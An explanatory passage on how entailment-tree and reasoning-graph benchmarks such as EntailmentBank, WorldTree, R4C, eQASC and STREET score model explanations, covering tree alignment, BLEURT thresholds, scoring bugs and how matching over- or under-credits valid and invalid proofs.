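A program can score a tree only if it can tell which sentences are premises, which are conclusions and how they connect. The simplest solution is to make the model use a fixed format. The instructions for *entailment bank*, the scoring program that Dalvi and colleagues released, ask for the linear notation with one line per question. The entry for the mirror tree would look like this, with line breaks added:

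```
$proof$ = sent1 & sent2 -> int1: when light hits a mirror, the light is reflected;
int1 & sent3 -> int2: when sunlight hits a mirror, the sunlight is reflected;
int2 & sent4 -> hypothesis;
```

The "sent" labels refer to the supplied sentences, so the model can't reword its leaves. In Task 3, "sent4" can be a different sentence for each retriever, and the entry also has to list the corpus sentence behind each label. In 2022, Amazon researchers adapted the program for their own system and changed it to use the sentences' permanent identifiers in this task.

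A model can write the same tree in several ways, for example by putting sent2 before sent1. This doesn't affect the score, because the program rebuilds the tree from the text before comparing it.

Dalvi and colleagues' model learned the format from 1,313 training trees, but a general-purpose model can learn it from a few examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, both now long out of date, with seven worked examples, each containing a hypothesis, 25 sentences and the gold proof. Seven examples are enough to show the notation but may not show how large the annotators usually made a step. A low score can therefore reflect a different style as well as poor reasoning.

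Many current models reason at length before they answer and might write the tree only at the end. The score then covers only the tree, so mistakes in the earlier reasoning don't count.

### Converting free prose into a tree

If a model has explained its answer in ordinary prose, a person or another model has to convert the explanation into premises, conclusions and links. The choices they make can change the score completely. Suppose a model writes:

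> Mirrors are reflective, so light bounces off them. Sunlight is light, so the sunlight that the student shines onto the mirror is reflected.

A literal conversion, using the labels from the mirror tree, has two steps:

```
s1 -> i1
i1 & s3 & s4 -> h
```

The first step lacks s2, the rule that reflective objects reflect light, because the model's prose doesn't include it. This tree has a leaf F1 of 0.86, but neither of its steps matches a step in the gold tree, so its step F1 is 0. A more generous conversion might include s2 as obvious and i2 as implied by the second sentence of the prose. The tree would then be identical to the gold tree and get a perfect score.

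The generous conversion may well capture what the prose meant, but it adds a premise and an intermediate conclusion that the model didn't write. A test that allows such additions can't detect missing premises. If the model had also written "mirrors absorb light", a converter that kept only the sentences leading to the conclusion would hide that error. A converter might also drop a "probably", or match a claim to a supplied sentence that is similar but not equivalent.

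*ARCHE* (2025) describes a test in which language models convert the reasoning in 70 scientific papers into trees. Each piece of information has a coordinate linking it to its origin, which makes additions easier to spot. The model writes a first version, and if an automatic check finds a fault, a second stage of corrections follows. The share of papers that need corrections is one measure of how well the model converts the reasoning.

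*ARCHE* tests the converter, so automatic correction makes sense there. It is riskier when testing the model that wrote the prose, because the corrector may mistake a bad argument for a bad conversion and repair it. It would be safer to correct only errors in the tree's form, such as a missing label, and leave any gaps in the logic as they are. The converter also shouldn't have access to the gold tree, which could influence how it fills those gaps.

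### Counting malformed output

Models sometimes break the format. Yang and colleagues give the example of a proof that includes the step "int1 & int2 -> hypothesis" without having derived int2. A model might also cite a sentence that isn't in the list, or write text that the program can't read.

It is fairest to score unreadable outputs as 0 and keep them in the average. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 10 of its outputs are unreadable, and 36 of the other 90 are perfect. Its score should be 36%, but leaving out the unreadable outputs would raise it to 40%. The number of unreadable outputs is also worth reporting, because a formatting problem is usually much easier to fix than a reasoning problem.

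When the predictions are in a plain list, Amazon's version of the scoring program matches each one to its question by line number. If someone deletes the line for a failed output, the program will compare every later tree with the wrong gold tree. If the missing lines are at the end of the file, the program leaves those questions out of the average.

Some systems discard malformed steps before scoring begins. Yang and colleagues' system proposes several steps at a time and throws away any with bad syntax or unavailable premises. In the 2023 system from Hong and colleagues, the model can only search for facts, combine premises or stop, and any other text counts as an invalid action. This filtering is legitimate, but the score then measures the whole system, not just the model.

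An output can also be readable without forming a single tree. In a sample of 50 imperfect outputs, Dalvi and colleagues found two in which the model derived an intermediate conclusion and never used it. The program can still score such an output, but the unused step lowers the model's precision unless it matches a step in the gold tree.

### Aligning the two trees

The program can compare leaves directly because both trees use the same labels for them. Intermediate conclusions are harder, since each model numbers and words its own. One model's int1 might correspond to int2 in the gold tree. The program therefore pairs up the intermediate conclusions before it compares the steps, and it does this by looking at the leaves beneath them:

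1. For each intermediate conclusion in either tree, collect all the leaves beneath it, including those several steps down.
2. Compare each of the model's leaf sets with each of the gold tree's, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of leaves that the two sets have in common, divided by the number of different leaves in the two sets together.
3. Pair each of the model's intermediate conclusions with the gold one that has the highest similarity, taking the first if there is a tie. If every similarity is 0, pair it with a blank.
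4. Relabel the model's intermediate conclusions with the labels of their gold partners.

In symbols, the Jaccard similarity of sets A and B is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, {s1, s2} and {s1, s2, s3} share two of three leaves, so their similarity is 2/3. This method works because conclusions that rest on the same facts often have the same meaning. But it ignores the wording of the conclusions, and it uses the best available match even if that match is poor.

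### The four scores

After relabelling, the program calculates four scores.

| Score | What counts as correct | How it is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | A leaf that is also in the gold tree | F1 and AllCorrect |
| Steps | A step with exactly the same premises as the gold step for the paired conclusion | F1 and AllCorrect |
| Intermediate conclusions | A sentence whose BLEURT similarity to its gold partner is above 0.28 | F1 and AllCorrect |
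| Overall | A tree whose leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions are all correct | AllCorrect only |

The step score depends only on labels and gives no partial credit within a step. If the gold step has three premises and the model uses two of them, the whole step counts as wrong. METGEN builds only steps with two premises, so it gets an overall score of 0 on the 26% of test trees that contain a larger step.

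BLEURT is a language model that estimates how close two sentences are in meaning. Dalvi and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 300 pairs of sentences. They used some of the pairs to choose the threshold of 0.28, which had an F1 of 89% on the rest. They also report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, meaning that BLEURT rejected about one in eight of the pairs that people considered equivalent and accepted one in five of those that people considered different.

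These errors accumulate in larger trees. If a model correctly paraphrases three intermediate conclusions and each has an 88% chance of passing, all three will pass only about 68% of the time (0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88), assuming the errors are independent. The threshold of 0.28 is a cut-off for scores from one version of BLEURT, bleurt-large-512, not a percentage. Another version could give the same pair of sentences a different score.

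Hong and colleagues point out two features of the released program that can inflate the F1 for intermediate conclusions. The program counts the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion, even though the model receives the hypothesis and can't get it wrong. It also allows several of the model's conclusions to be paired with the same gold conclusion without penalty.

The METGEN team also found a bug in the scoring program, which set AllCorrect for intermediate conclusions to 1 whenever precision was 1, even if the model had left out some of the gold conclusions. After a correction in May 2022, the published figure for Dalvi and colleagues' largest model on Task 2 fell from 53.2% to 31.5%. Older papers may still contain the inflated figures, so comparing this score across papers requires knowing which version of the program produced it.

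### Scoring a valid alternative to the mirror tree

The rules are easier to follow with an example. The gold tree for the mirror question has these steps:

```
s1 & s2 -> i1
i1 & s3 -> i2
i2 & s4 -> h
```

Suppose that a model uses the same four leaves but arranges them differently:

```
s1 & s2 -> i1
s3 & s4 -> j: sunlight, a kind of light, is shone onto a mirror
i1 & j -> h
```

A careful reader would accept every step in both the gold tree and the model's tree. The gold tree first derives what happens when sunlight hits a mirror, then applies this to the student. The model's tree first derives that the student is shining a kind of light onto a mirror, then applies the rule about light and mirrors.

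The program aligns the trees by comparing the leaves beneath each intermediate conclusion. In the gold tree, the leaves beneath i1 are s1 and s2, and those beneath i2 are s1, s2 and s3.

| Model's conclusion | Leaves beneath it | Similarity to gold i1 | Similarity to gold i2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | s1, s2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 |
| j | s3, s4 | 0/4 = 0 | 1/4 |

The model's i1 pairs with the gold i1. The only leaf that j has in common with i2 is s3, out of four different leaves in the two sets. A similarity of 1/4 is low, but it is better than 0, so j pairs with i2 and takes its label. The program can now compare the steps:

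| Conclusion | Gold premises | Model's premises after relabelling | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | s1, s2 | s1, s2 | Yes |
| i2 | i1, s3 | s3, s4 | No |
| h | i2, s4 | i1, i2 | No |

The model's tree and the gold tree have three steps each and share one, so precision and recall are both 1/3 and the step F1 is 0.33. The leaf F1 is 1.0 because the two trees have the same leaves.

The two versions of i1 are identical, so the score for intermediate conclusions depends on whether BLEURT counts j and i2 as a match. j is the claim that sunlight is shone onto a mirror, while i2 is the claim that sunlight is reflected when it hits one. These are different claims in similar words. The F1 is 1.0 if they count as a match and 0.5 if they don't.

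The tree's Overall AllCorrect score is 0 either way because two of its steps don't match the gold tree, even though the proof is valid. A more gradual measure, such as graph edit distance, would give it some credit for being close to the gold tree.

The released program aligns this tree slightly differently because it includes the hypothesis, h, among the intermediate conclusions. h rests on all four leaves, two of which are beneath j, so the program pairs j with h, at a similarity of 2/4, instead of with i2. The step F1 is still 0.33 and the overall score 0.

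## Where matching gives too little or too much credit

The rearranged mirror tree got an overall score of 0, though a careful reader would accept every step in it. Matching can also give a high score to a tree whose conclusion doesn't follow. The two errors need separate treatment because stricter scoring reduces undeserved credit but also rejects more valid trees.

### Merged and split steps

Valid trees most often lose credit, according to Dalvi and colleagues, because the model has arranged the same leaves in a different way. One example is the question about which phase of the moon follows a waxing gibbous. The gold tree proves the answer in a single step from three leaves:

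- A full moon occurs after a waxing gibbous moon.
- A full moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
- A waxing gibbous is a kind of phase of the moon.

The gold step has three premises, but the METGEN system of Hong and colleagues generates only two-premise steps, so it needed two steps. The first derives that a full moon and a waxing gibbous are both phases of the moon, and the second combines this with the remaining leaf. The leaf F1 is 1 because both trees use the same leaves. The step F1 is 0 because neither of METGEN's steps has the gold step's three premises.

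Merging steps has a similar effect. The table below scores three valid variants of the mirror tree, whose gold version has three steps.

| Variant | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Overall AllCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four leaves lead to the hypothesis in one step | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first two steps become one, from s1, s2 and s3 to i2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The tree narrows light to sunlight before it brings in the mirror | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

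In the second variant, the final step still matches the gold tree but the merged one doesn't. Precision is therefore 1/2 and recall 1/3.

Step F1 can also be 0 when a proof has many leaves and the model groups them differently from the annotator. In an example from Dalvi and colleagues, a student leaves a bar of chocolate in the sun, and the question is which of its properties changes as it melts. The annotator and the model both used the same leaves to prove that its shape changes. Both trees are valid, but they have no steps in common.

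Models may often merge steps. On the validation questions for Task 2, the gold proofs averaged 3.2 steps, while the proofs from three systems that Yang and colleagues tested averaged between 2.6 and 2.9. Some of the missing steps could be harmless mergers and others real gaps, but the step score penalises both.

### How often valid trees lose credit

Dalvi and colleagues read 50 imperfect trees from their own models and sorted them by what had gone wrong. The shares are approximate.

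| Problem | Share of imperfect trees |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing leaves | 50% |
| None: the tree is valid and the score is wrong | 25% |
| Right leaves, but invalid steps | 20% |
| Intermediate conclusions that lead nowhere | 5% |
| Right premises, but a wrong intermediate conclusion | Under 5% |

They also took 50 random trees from Task 1, perfect or not, and judged 58% of them correct. The automatic score for Task 1 was about 35%, which suggests that matching missed roughly two in five of the valid trees. The 35% is for the whole test set, not these 50 trees, so part of the gap may be due to chance in which trees were sampled.

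If 58% of the Task 1 trees are valid and only 35% match, about a third of the trees that don't match are valid. In the first sample, the share was a quarter. But half of the trees in that sample had wrong leaves, which is rare in Task 1, so much of the sample probably came from the harder tasks, where more of the trees that don't match are wrong.

### Valid explanations that use other facts

Tasks 1 and 2 limit the model to a short list of sentences, so a valid alternative usually has the same leaves as the gold tree. A model that can choose from a whole corpus can build an argument from different facts. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, studied how often this matters. They had noticed that some of their systems wrote convincing explanations but got low scores. They used WorldTree explanations, which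 are sets of facts rather than trees.

One question is what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor causes a process to happen. One system's explanation was that tree roots decrease soil erosion, clearing a forest means cutting down trees, and soil erosion increases with deforestation. This explanation is good, but it scores zero because it shares no facts with the gold one.

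To find out how many useful facts the gold explanations leave out, Jansen and colleagues asked three science teachers, each with 8 to 20 years of experience, to rate facts for relevance. Rating every fact for every question would have taken about 40 million judgements, so two language models each picked 20 facts per question, and the researchers added any gold facts that both had missed. This left 126,000 question-fact pairs to rate. Two teachers rated most of them.

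| Teachers' rating | Facts in the gold explanation | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Core: addresses the main topic of the question | 8,579 | 7,245 |
| Important: supports the core facts | 9,063 | 36,399 |
| Extra detail: useful, but leaves no gap if omitted | 2,846 | 36,962 |
| Irrelevant | 315 | 24,795 |

The teachers considered nearly all of the gold facts relevant, but they also found about 80,600 relevant facts outside the gold explanations. That is around 18 per question, while a gold explanation contains six facts on average.

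The teachers often disagreed. They gave the same rating 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). In 88% of the disagreements, the two ratings were only one point apart. Some teachers wanted fuller explanations than others, a problem the annotators of the gold explanations also had.

Jansen and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact counts as relevant even if one teacher called it extra detail and the other called it irrelevant. This inflates the figure of 80,600. There are about 43,600 core and important facts, still twice the number of gold facts, but rounding inflates this count too.

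A relevant fact also isn't necessarily part of another valid proof. Having 18 more relevant facts gives a model more material for alternative proofs, but the facts might not combine into a complete argument. Someone has to read the whole explanation to check whether they do.

### Errors that change the ranking of systems

If matching lowered every system's score by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. To test whether it does, Jansen and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements for three systems on 50 questions. The first system generated its facts with a language model, the second used the eight facts a ranking model scored highest, and the third filled in templates for common kinds of scientific explanation. All three gave explanations of about eight facts, so length couldn't explain the differences between them.

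The main score was the harmonic mean of completeness and relevance, which is the share of an explanation's facts that are relevant. For the automatic score, an explanation was complete if it had every gold fact that the teachers considered core or important. For the hand check, one of the researchers judged whether the facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap. A teacher agreed with the researcher's judgements of completeness 89% of the time.

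| System | Automatic score | Score by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Writes facts | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Ranks facts | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Fills in templates | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The template system's automatic score was almost twice that of the system that wrote its own facts, but the two systems scored the same when graded by hand. Matching underestimated the completeness of both. It also underestimated the relevance of the written facts (0.53, compared with 0.82 by hand), but was nearly right about the templates (0.74, compared with 0.79). One probable reason is that the automatic score counts a fact as irrelevant if the teachers hadn't rated it.

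A fuller answer key can change which system comes first. In a separate test, systems ranked all the facts in the store and were scored from 0 to 1 on how close to the top they placed the relevant ones. With the gold explanations as the key, a system based on the language model RoBERTa scored 0.57 and the ranking system scored 0.49. When the key was every fact that the teachers considered core or important, the ranking system led with 0.63 to the RoBERTa system's 0.61. The ranking system had an advantage in the second comparison because it had learned from the teachers' ratings, while the RoBERTa system had learned from the gold explanations.

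Entailment trees have the same problem. Hong and colleagues had three students judge the trees that METGEN and two versions of Dalvi and colleagues' system produced for 100 test questions. The students agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76 for whole trees.

| System | Task 1, matching | Task 1, students | Task 2, matching | Task 2, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues' system | 35% | 46% | 21% | 26% |
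| The same, writing one step at a time | 35% | 47% | 25% | 35% |
| METGEN | 36% | 53% | 27% | 39% |

On Task 1, the three systems scored within one point of each other under matching, but the students rated METGEN six points ahead. METGEN probably lost the most credit under matching because it can't match gold trees with larger steps. The students also rejected steps that only repeated a premise, which a pure test of validity would accept. Even so, they accepted more trees than matching did in every case.

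Scores for individual steps can also hide differences in validity. When Yang and colleagues added a search that favours steps a verifier rates as valid, their system's step F1 on Task 2 rose only from 45.9% to 47.2%. But in samples of 100 steps, the share the researchers judged valid rose from 65% to 77%.

The same difficulty arises in tests of more recent models. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models engineering problems based on expert-written templates. Each template computes the answer and all the intermediate quantities of one solution, and the researchers measured how many of those quantities appeared in the model's solution. A valid solution that uses a different method can leave some of them out.

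Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, got almost the same share of final answers right, 98.7% and 98.8%. Simple matching of intermediate quantities showed a difference between them, but it was no longer statistically significant when Gull and colleagues set aside the quantities that each model's own route didn't need. They conclude that their measure ranks models by how much of the expert route each one shows, "not how soundly it reasons".

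### Right leaves, invalid steps

A model can most easily earn undeserved credit in Task 1 by using every sentence it is given, since all of them are gold leaves. A high leaf F1 on this task is therefore hardly evidence of reasoning. Dalvi and colleagues' largest model had a leaf F1 of 99.0% but a step F1 of only 51.5%.

Most of the sentences in Task 2 are distractors, so a model can't score well by using all of them. The same model's leaf F1 of 89.1% there therefore reflects skill at choosing facts, but it is no evidence that the model combined them properly.

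About a fifth of the 50 imperfect trees that Dalvi and colleagues read had the right leaves but invalid steps. In one example, the question is whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the answer is no. The model chose the right leaves, so the leaf F1 is 1. Two of these leaves are that a person is in a dark room and that a person is looking into it. The model concluded from them that the person outside can see the person inside, which doesn't follow and contradicts the answer that the tree is supposed to prove.

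The step score ignores the wording of conclusions, so it can also miss an invalid step. In another example, the hypothesis is that compression waves make objects move in the same direction as the wave. The gold tree first establishes that longitudinal waves are also called compression waves. The model used the right premises at each step, but it wrote the hypothesis in place of this intermediate conclusion, then derived it again in the last step. The step F1 is 1 because all the premises match, even though the premises of the first step don't support its conclusion. Only the score for intermediate conclusions can detect this error.

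### Similar wording, different claims

BLEURT, which scores the intermediate conclusions, accepts about one in five of the wrong ones. A wrong conclusion often shares most of its words with the right one, since the annotator and the model are writing about the same facts. The two may differ by a single word, such as "not".

Automatic measures of similarity are often bad at noticing negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) gives an example in which BLEURT-20 scored a sentence at 0.67 even though it negated the reference sentence as well as paraphrasing it. EntailmentBank uses an earlier version of BLEURT, so this example doesn't establish that a negated conclusion would pass its threshold of 0.28. But the weakness is common among measures built on language models of this kind. Anschütz and colleagues reduced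 it by training a small version of BLEURT on pairs of negated and paraphrased sentences.

BLEURT also rejects about one in eight correct paraphrases. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average, but they also make good and bad models look more alike. Suppose that 30% of one model's intermediate conclusions are right and 90% of another's are. If BLEURT makes errors at the same rates for both, it will accept about 40% of the first model's conclusions and 81% of the second's, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 41.

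The way the program pairs conclusions also gives undeserved credit. Hong and colleagues describe a tree in which the model combined a gold leaf with a distractor and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The program paired both this conclusion and the model's copy of the hypothesis with the hypothesis, so the F1 for intermediate conclusions was 1 even though the step F1 was 0. On Task 3, Dalvi and colleagues' largest model had an F1 of 35.9% for intermediate conclusions and 7.4% for steps, and this kind of pairing may explain part of the difference.

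Researchers still use similarity to match reasoning steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes a test of multimodal models in which a program turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model's step matches a reference step if the cosine similarity of their lists is above 0.35 (the maximum is 1). According to the paper, a model with a high match score and a wrong answer reasoned faithfully but went wrong at the end. The model may instead have made its mistake earlier, in a step that closely resembles the right one.

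### One bad step in ten

Partial credit can give an invalid proof a nearly perfect score. Suppose a gold tree has ten steps with two premises each, and therefore eleven leaves. A model reproduces the tree but omits one leaf, which makes the step that needed it invalid. The other nine steps match, so step precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Leaf F1 is 0.95, since the model's ten leaves are all correct and only one is missing.

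Every step in a tree contributes to the hypothesis, so one gap usually leaves the hypothesis unproved. The exception is a gap in a step that supports a premise the argument didn't need.

Suppose a second model reproduces the whole gold tree but adds a true, unnecessary premise to one step. Its proof is valid, but because of the extra premise, one step in ten doesn't match. The step F1 is again 0.90, and the leaf F1 is 0.96. The two models have almost the same scores, although only the second has proved the hypothesis.

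Wrong solutions to engineering problems can also earn a lot of partial credit. In Gull and colleagues' test, wrong-answer solutions from the four least accurate models still contained 46% to 59% of the expert solution's intermediate quantities. Chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. This credit is reasonable as a measure of how much of the work a model got right, but not as a measure of validity.

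Numbers can also match when the reasoning behind them is wrong. Gull and colleagues tested their checks on 60 solutions that had correct answers but contained a planted misstatement of a rule. The checks that used fixed rules, such as matching quantities and recomputing arithmetic, flagged none of the 60. Language models asked to judge the steps did better, but none of the four tested marked more than about a third of the misstatements as errors.

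### Whether AllCorrect solves the problem

AllCorrect gives no partial credit, so the tree with one bad step in ten would get 0 instead of 0.90. The valid tree with an unnecessary premise would also get 0. AllCorrect removes most of the undeserved credit, but it doesn't distinguish an invalid tree from a valid one that differs from the gold tree.

An Overall AllCorrect score of 1 is fairly good evidence of validity. If the gold tree has only one step, the model's tree must have the same premises and the same hypothesis, so it is exactly as valid as the gold tree. In larger trees, BLEURT might score a wrong intermediate conclusion as a match, but all the leaves and premises still have to match.

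A score of 0 is much harder to interpret, especially for large trees. The table below gives the results of Dalvi and colleagues' largest model on Task 2, by number of steps in the gold tree.

| Steps in gold tree | Questions | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Overall AllCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0% | 82.2% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5% | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9% | 33.2% | 7.9% |
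| 5 | 28 | 87.3% | 27.9% | 0% |
| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5% | 11.9% | 0% |

Overall AllCorrect falls from 79.3% on one-step trees to 0% on trees with five or more steps, though not steadily. Three of the 38 four-step trees were perfect, but none of the 52 three-step trees were.

The model produced a perfect tree for 25.6% of the 340 questions. Of these trees, 69 had one step, 15 had two and 3 had four. In a one-step tree, the model only has to choose the right leaves and combine them, so the overall score for multistep reasoning mostly reflects questions that need a single step.

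Part of the fall must be due to harder reasoning, because leaf scores fall too. Valid alternatives in Task 2 usually have the same leaves as the gold tree, so rearranging the tree has little effect on those scores. The model chose exactly the right leaves for 87.4% of one-step trees but only 5.9% of trees with six or more steps.

The rest of the fall may come from valid trees that don't match the expert-written ones. With two premises per step, the number of possible arrangements grows from 15 for a three-step tree to 945 for a five-step one. Yang and colleagues warn that scores by proof length may exaggerate how badly models do on long proofs, which are especially likely to have valid alternatives.

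Rearrangement may lower scores even for one-step trees. The model chose exactly the right leaves for 76 of these 87 trees but got a perfect score for only 69. For the remaining seven, it must have used more steps than the annotator, because a single step containing all the leaves would have matched. Some of those seven trees could be valid, like METGEN's tree about the moon.

AllCorrect also gives no credit for the correct parts of an imperfect tree. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from imperfect trees and found that 30 were valid and another 13 were nearly valid. Most of the others either repeated a premise or drew a conclusion that relied on a fact from elsewhere in the supplied sentences. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know which of these errors it is making, and a score of 0 for the whole tree doesn't show that.

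For these reasons, it is better to report step F1 and Overall AllCorrect together, broken down by tree size, and to have people read a sample of the trees that don't match. The table below lists what readers can and can't infer from each score.

| Score | What a high value means | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf F1, with only gold leaves supplied | The model used the sentences it received. The steps may all be invalid. | The model ignored some of the sentences. The proof may have gaps, or the missing leaves may have been unnecessary. |
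| Leaf F1, with distractors or a corpus | The model chose mostly the same facts as the annotator. It may have combined them badly. | The model chose different facts. They may be irrelevant, or they may support another valid proof. |
| Step F1 | Most steps have the same premises as the gold steps. One invalid step may still leave the hypothesis unproved, and the conclusions may be wrong. | The model grouped its premises differently. Every step may still be valid. |
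| F1 for intermediate conclusions | The conclusions resemble the gold ones. They may differ in an important word, or not follow from the model's premises. | The model made different claims, or made the same claims in words that BLEURT didn't recognise. The proof may still be valid. |
| Overall AllCorrect, for one tree | The tree is almost identical to the gold tree and is probably as valid. | The tree differs from the gold tree somewhere. It may be invalid, or it may be a valid alternative. |

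## Scoring when several proofs are valid

Researchers now use scores based on a single gold tree to train models as well as to rank them. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on EntailmentBank's Task 2 by rewarding trees that resembled the gold tree. The reward is 2 × F1 − 1 for leaves and 3 × F1 − 1.5 for steps, so a perfect match earns 2.5 points, not counting a separate reward for correct formatting.

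In the mirror example, a model that combines all four leaves in one valid step earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A model that copies the gold structure but writes a false intermediate conclusion earns the full 2.5, because the reward compares only labels. A model trained on this reward may learn the annotators' habits as much as how to write valid proofs.

To rely less on one tree, researchers have collected several gold proofs for each question, given credit for partly matching structure, and generated problems whose valid proofs a program can list or check.

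### Collecting several gold proofs

*R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) collected three explanations for each of 4,588 questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers wrote them, not experts, but only 45 of 256 passed the qualification test. Each explanation is a short list of three-part facts, such as "Malfunkshun / is / a rock band". Unlike an entailment tree, the list doesn't show what follows from what.

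A program scores a model's explanation by pairing the explanation's facts one to one with the facts in each of the three references. Each pair gets a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on spelling, and the program keeps the reference whose pairs have the highest total score. Precision is that total divided by the number of facts in the model's explanation, and recall is the total divided by the number of facts in the reference.

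Inoue and colleagues tested the method on new explanations that qualified workers wrote for 100 questions. The average F1 was 69.0 against one reference, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. The explanations were the same each time, so the scores rose only because there were more references to match. The third reference added less than the second, and even with all three, the human-written explanations scored 24 points below perfect. Some of that gap is due to differences in wording, such as one person writing "is in" where another writes "is located in".

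Choosing the reference with the highest total similarity can also lower the F1 score, because it favors longer references, which offer more chances to match. Suppose a model writes two facts whose total similarity is 1.8 with a two-fact reference and 1.9 with a five-fact one. The program picks the five-fact reference, which gives an F1 of 0.54, though the two-fact one would have given 0.90.

Another approach is to collect possible proofs automatically and have people rate them. Jhamtani and Clark (2020) did this in *Learning to Explain* for QASC, a set of science questions that each came with a single two-fact explanation. Their program searched 17 million sentences for up to ten pairs of facts per question. For example, it paired "static electricity can cause sparks" with "sparks can start a forest fire" to explain how static electricity can cause a forest fire. Three crowd workers then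 judged whether each pair was a reasonable argument for the answer.

The resulting dataset, eQASC, has 98,780 rated pairs, about 26% of them valid. That averages 2.6 valid explanations per question, so many questions have more than one. But the workers' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37. The search found no valid pair for 24% of the questions, even though every QASC question was designed to have one, so a model could easily find a valid explanation that isn't in the pool.

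### Why more gold proofs are not enough

Most explanations in *R4C* have two facts, and all of those in eQASC do. Longer proofs can vary much more. There are 4 ways to arrange three leaves in a tree, but 236 ways to arrange five and 2,752 to arrange six. Not all of these arrangements are valid, but a proof with five leaves could have many more valid versions than three annotators would write.

Alternative facts multiply the number of possible trees. If each of five leaves has one acceptable substitute, there are 32 sets of leaves, each with up to 236 arrangements, for a total of up to 7,552 trees. Jansen and colleagues found that teachers considered many facts relevant that were not in the gold explanations, which suggests that substitutes are common.

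EntailmentBank took about 600 hours with one tree per question, so three trees per question would take about 1,800 hours and ten about 6,000. Even ten would miss some valid proofs, and annotators might spend much of that time writing the same few obvious ones.

Extra gold trees are most useful with a strict score. AllCorrect requires a model's tree to match a gold tree completely, so adding valid gold trees rarely gives credit to an invalid tree. With partial credit, each added gold tree also makes it more likely that an invalid tree will earn points for a near match.

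### STREET's reasoning graphs

It takes less work to keep one gold proof and measure how far the model's proof is from it. *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that does this for five kinds of question: school science, two kinds of maths problem, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and descriptions of changes in a toy world. The abstract gives 35,800 questions, but the paper's table lists 19,096. The lower figure fits the reported average of 7.8 steps per question much better, since there are 151,093 steps in all.

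STREET uses reasoning graphs instead of trees, so that one sentence can support several conclusions. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The April figure is needed to calculate both the May figure and the total, so a tree would have to include it twice. The graphs also contain the question and any answer options. The model doesn't receive a hypothesis, so it has to find the answer itself.

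The science proofs came from EntailmentBank, and a program extracted the toy-world steps. Experts annotated the other 14,730 steps in 1,467 paid hours, or about six minutes per step, roughly the same as for EntailmentBank. The maths problems already had written solutions, so the annotators only had to mark which sentences supported which. For the logic puzzles, they also had to write the solutions.

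Two rounds of annotation agreed well on which links belonged in a graph, with a kappa of 0.79. But this mostly reflects agreement about how to connect existing sentences, so it doesn't show that two experts would write the same proof. Ribeiro and colleagues also had experts write graphs from scratch for 100 questions. These resembled the gold graphs less on the logic puzzles and one set of maths problems, mainly because the answers could be explained in several valid ways.

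STREET has a strict score and a soft one, and both are 0 if the model's answer is wrong. The strict score, called graph accuracy, requires the same links as the gold graph and equivalent intermediate conclusions. For science questions and logic puzzles, two conclusions are equivalent if their BLEURT score is above 0.25, a slightly more lenient threshold than EntailmentBank's 0.28. For maths, they are equivalent if they contain the same numbers. By that rule, "48 / 2 = 24 clips in May" matches the same sum with the wrong month, but not "half of 48 is 24", which lacks the 2.

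The soft score uses graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces a node (a sentence) or an edge (a link between two sentences).

Similarity = 1 − edit distance / (number of nodes and edges in the larger graph)

The exact distance can take a very long time to compute for large graphs, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with NetworkX, a standard software library. By default, its *graph edit distance* function adds 1 to the distance for each edge inserted or deleted and nothing for matching one edge with another.

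On the science questions, a version of T5 that Ribeiro and colleagues trained scored 17.1% on graph accuracy and 44.1% on similarity. The similarity score could be higher because it gave credit to valid alternative proofs or to proofs with errors, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

### An invalid proof that scores higher than a valid one

The first two steps of the mirror tree make a small gold tree of their own, with the hypothesis that when sunlight hits a mirror, the sunlight is reflected:

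```
s1 & s2 -> i
i & s3 -> h
```

The leaves are the same as in the full tree, and i is the conclusion that light is reflected when it hits a mirror. The tree has five nodes and four edges, for a total of nine.

Suppose a model puts everything into one valid step:

```
s1 & s2 & s3 -> h
```

The obvious way to turn this into the gold tree takes six edits: adding i, deleting the edges from s1 and s2 to h, and adding edges from s1 to i, s2 to i, and i to h. The similarity is then 1 − 6/9, or 0.33.

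The program needs fewer edits if it can relabel a supplied sentence. It can relabel s1 as i, keeping the existing edge to h, and then add a new s1 with an edge to i. It then deletes the edge from s2 to h and adds one from s2 to i. These five edits give a similarity of 0.44.

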